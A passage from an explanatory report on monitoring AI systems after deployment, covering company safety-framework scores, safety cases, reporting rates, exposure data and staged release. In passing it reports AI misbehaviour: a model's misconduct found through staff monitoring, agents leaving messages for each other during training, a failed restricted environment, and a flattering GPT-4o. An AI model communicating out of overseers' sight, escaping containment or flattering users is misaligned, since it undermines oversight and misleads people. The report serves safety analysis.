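One criterion is whether a company has a process for finding new kinds of risk after deployment. Nine of the 12 companies scored 10 percent or less, while Meta and Cohere scored highest, at 50 percent. Another criterion is how the company would add a newly found risk to its risk models. Ten companies scored 10 percent or less on this, while Meta scored 75 percent because it commits to designing new tests for newly identified threats. However, Meta's process starts only when a model can enable someone to carry out an entire threat scenario,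 so a less capable model could do harm without triggering it.

Microsoft promises to repeat its tests at least every six months, and the South Korean company Naver promises to do so every three months or when performance has increased sixfold. Like the hospitals' second scores, these tests mostly measure risks that are already on the list. Ten companies also scored 10 percent or less on monitoring changes outside the model, such as attackers becoming more capable.

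The scores rate companies' written policies, and what a company does can be better or worse than its policy. OpenAI found its long-running model's misbehaviour by monitoring its own staff's use of the model, regardless of what was in its policy, but Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card after committing to share evaluation results. The assessment also covers a policy that Anthropic replaced in February 2026, and the researchers' organisation, SaferAI, had helped write the policy of G42, which came third. The scores are still useful because a regulator or customer can hold a company only to what it has written down.

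California's SB 53 gives these documents some legal force. It requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers internal deployment, and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation of the developer's own framework. The fines give developers a reason to keep their commitments, but also to make fewer or vaguer ones.

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring developers to make a safety case before continuing a frontier training run. Developers would have to make it during the phase in which OpenAI's own agents had first left messages for each other, well before the usual tests for release. Stelling and colleagues describe three arguments that a safety case for an AI model typically uses: the model can't do the harm, the safeguards would stop it, or the model is unlikely to try. The argument from inability weakens as training makes the model more capable. The argument from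 safeguards depends on a restricted environment like the one that failed in July. Developers would therefore need to revise the safety case during the run, and somebody would need the authority to stop the run when a claim failed. The proposal is promising because the safety case would come early enough to prevent harm during testing, but the proposal is too new for anyone to know whether it reveals hazards that developers would otherwise miss.

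### Exposure, missing denominators and lost data

Monitoring usually finds a hazard only after people have been exposed to it. If staff report a fraction q of the events that a hazard causes, on average about 1/q events will have occurred by the first report, or about 17 at the 6 percent reporting rate that Shebl and colleagues cited. In a larger system, those 17 events happen sooner but harm just as many people.

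Reports also seldom state how much the system was used. If one company reports 20 crashes in 10 million miles and another reports five in 1 million, the second has fewer crashes but 2.5 times the crash rate. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that the US government's crash reports for automated cars don't include the distance driven, and that several reports may describe the same crash. One study could compare Waymo's cars with human drivers because it had the cars' total distance, 7.14 million miles, but such data usually come from the company being evaluated.

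Dividing reported events by the number of treatments accounts for changes in workload, but not for changes in how readily staff report. At the radiotherapy site with 20 reported events, staff reported two in one quarter and 12 in the next, although the number of treatments stayed between 1,995 and 2,368 a quarter throughout the year. The rate rose about sixfold, but the counts alone aren't enough to tell whether treatment became more dangerous or staff became more willing to report.

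These objections matter more for measuring risk than for finding hazards. One crash of an unfamiliar kind is enough to justify a new entry on the hazard list, even if nobody knows how many miles the cars drove. The mileage matters when the team decides which hazard to deal with first.

Lin and colleagues also warn that a company may be unable to recover data on exposure, failures and operating conditions if it didn't plan before deployment to collect it. Their position paper doesn't measure how often this happens, but the reasoning is sound. Anthropic could find its January incident months later only because it had kept the transcripts. With only the final scores, it would probably never have found the incident.

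The records have to cover causes as well as outcomes. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the stage at which an AI agent's failure becomes visible from the stage that made it possible. An agent might delete the wrong files during use because someone gave it too many permissions at deployment, or because a software update later moved a button. If the log shows only the deletion, the developer may retrain the model when they should have reduced the agent's permissions.

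People can also disagree about whether complete records show a problem. Vadlamani and colleagues cite COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica argued that COMPAS discriminated against Black defendants, because its false positive rate differed between racial groups. The developer replied that the tool was fair by another standard, under which a given score should mean the same risk in every group. More monitoring wouldn't have settled this, because the two sides were applying different tests. A team can avoid some of these disputes by writing down before release what result would count as a failure.

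### Releasing in stages

A developer can limit the harm by starting with few users and adding more only if the early results are good. If a fault harms one user in 10,000, releasing the system to 10 million people at once will harm about 1,000 of them. If 30,000 people receive it first, the fault will harm about three, and there is a 95 percent chance of at least one case. If the developer notices the fault and stops the rollout at that stage, it prevents nearly all the harm.

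Staged release works much less well for rare faults. If a fault harms one user in a million, the first stage has only about a 3 percent chance of revealing it. As in drug trials, the first stage can also miss harms that develop slowly, and the first users may differ from later ones. For example, staff who volunteer to test a chatbot probably won't include many people in a mental health crisis.

Someone also has to measure the right thing during each stage. A longer trial of the flattering version of GPT-4o, using the same measurements, might only have made OpenAI more confident in it.

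The most serious objection is that some harms can't be undone. Stelling and colleagues argue that older industries improved gradually by learning from accidents, and that this may not be possible with AI-enabled biological weapons or the loss of control over an AI system. Releasing a model to only 1,000 users at first makes it less likely that someone will obtain workable instructions for a pathogen, but if one of them does, the harm could be as great as if the developer had released the model to everyone.

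Staging can still help against these hazards if the developer watches for milder signs, such as users getting answers to dangerous questions that the safeguards should block, and treats them as seriously as an accident. The developer also needs to be able to withdraw the model. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, can no longer do this because other people can keep their copies.
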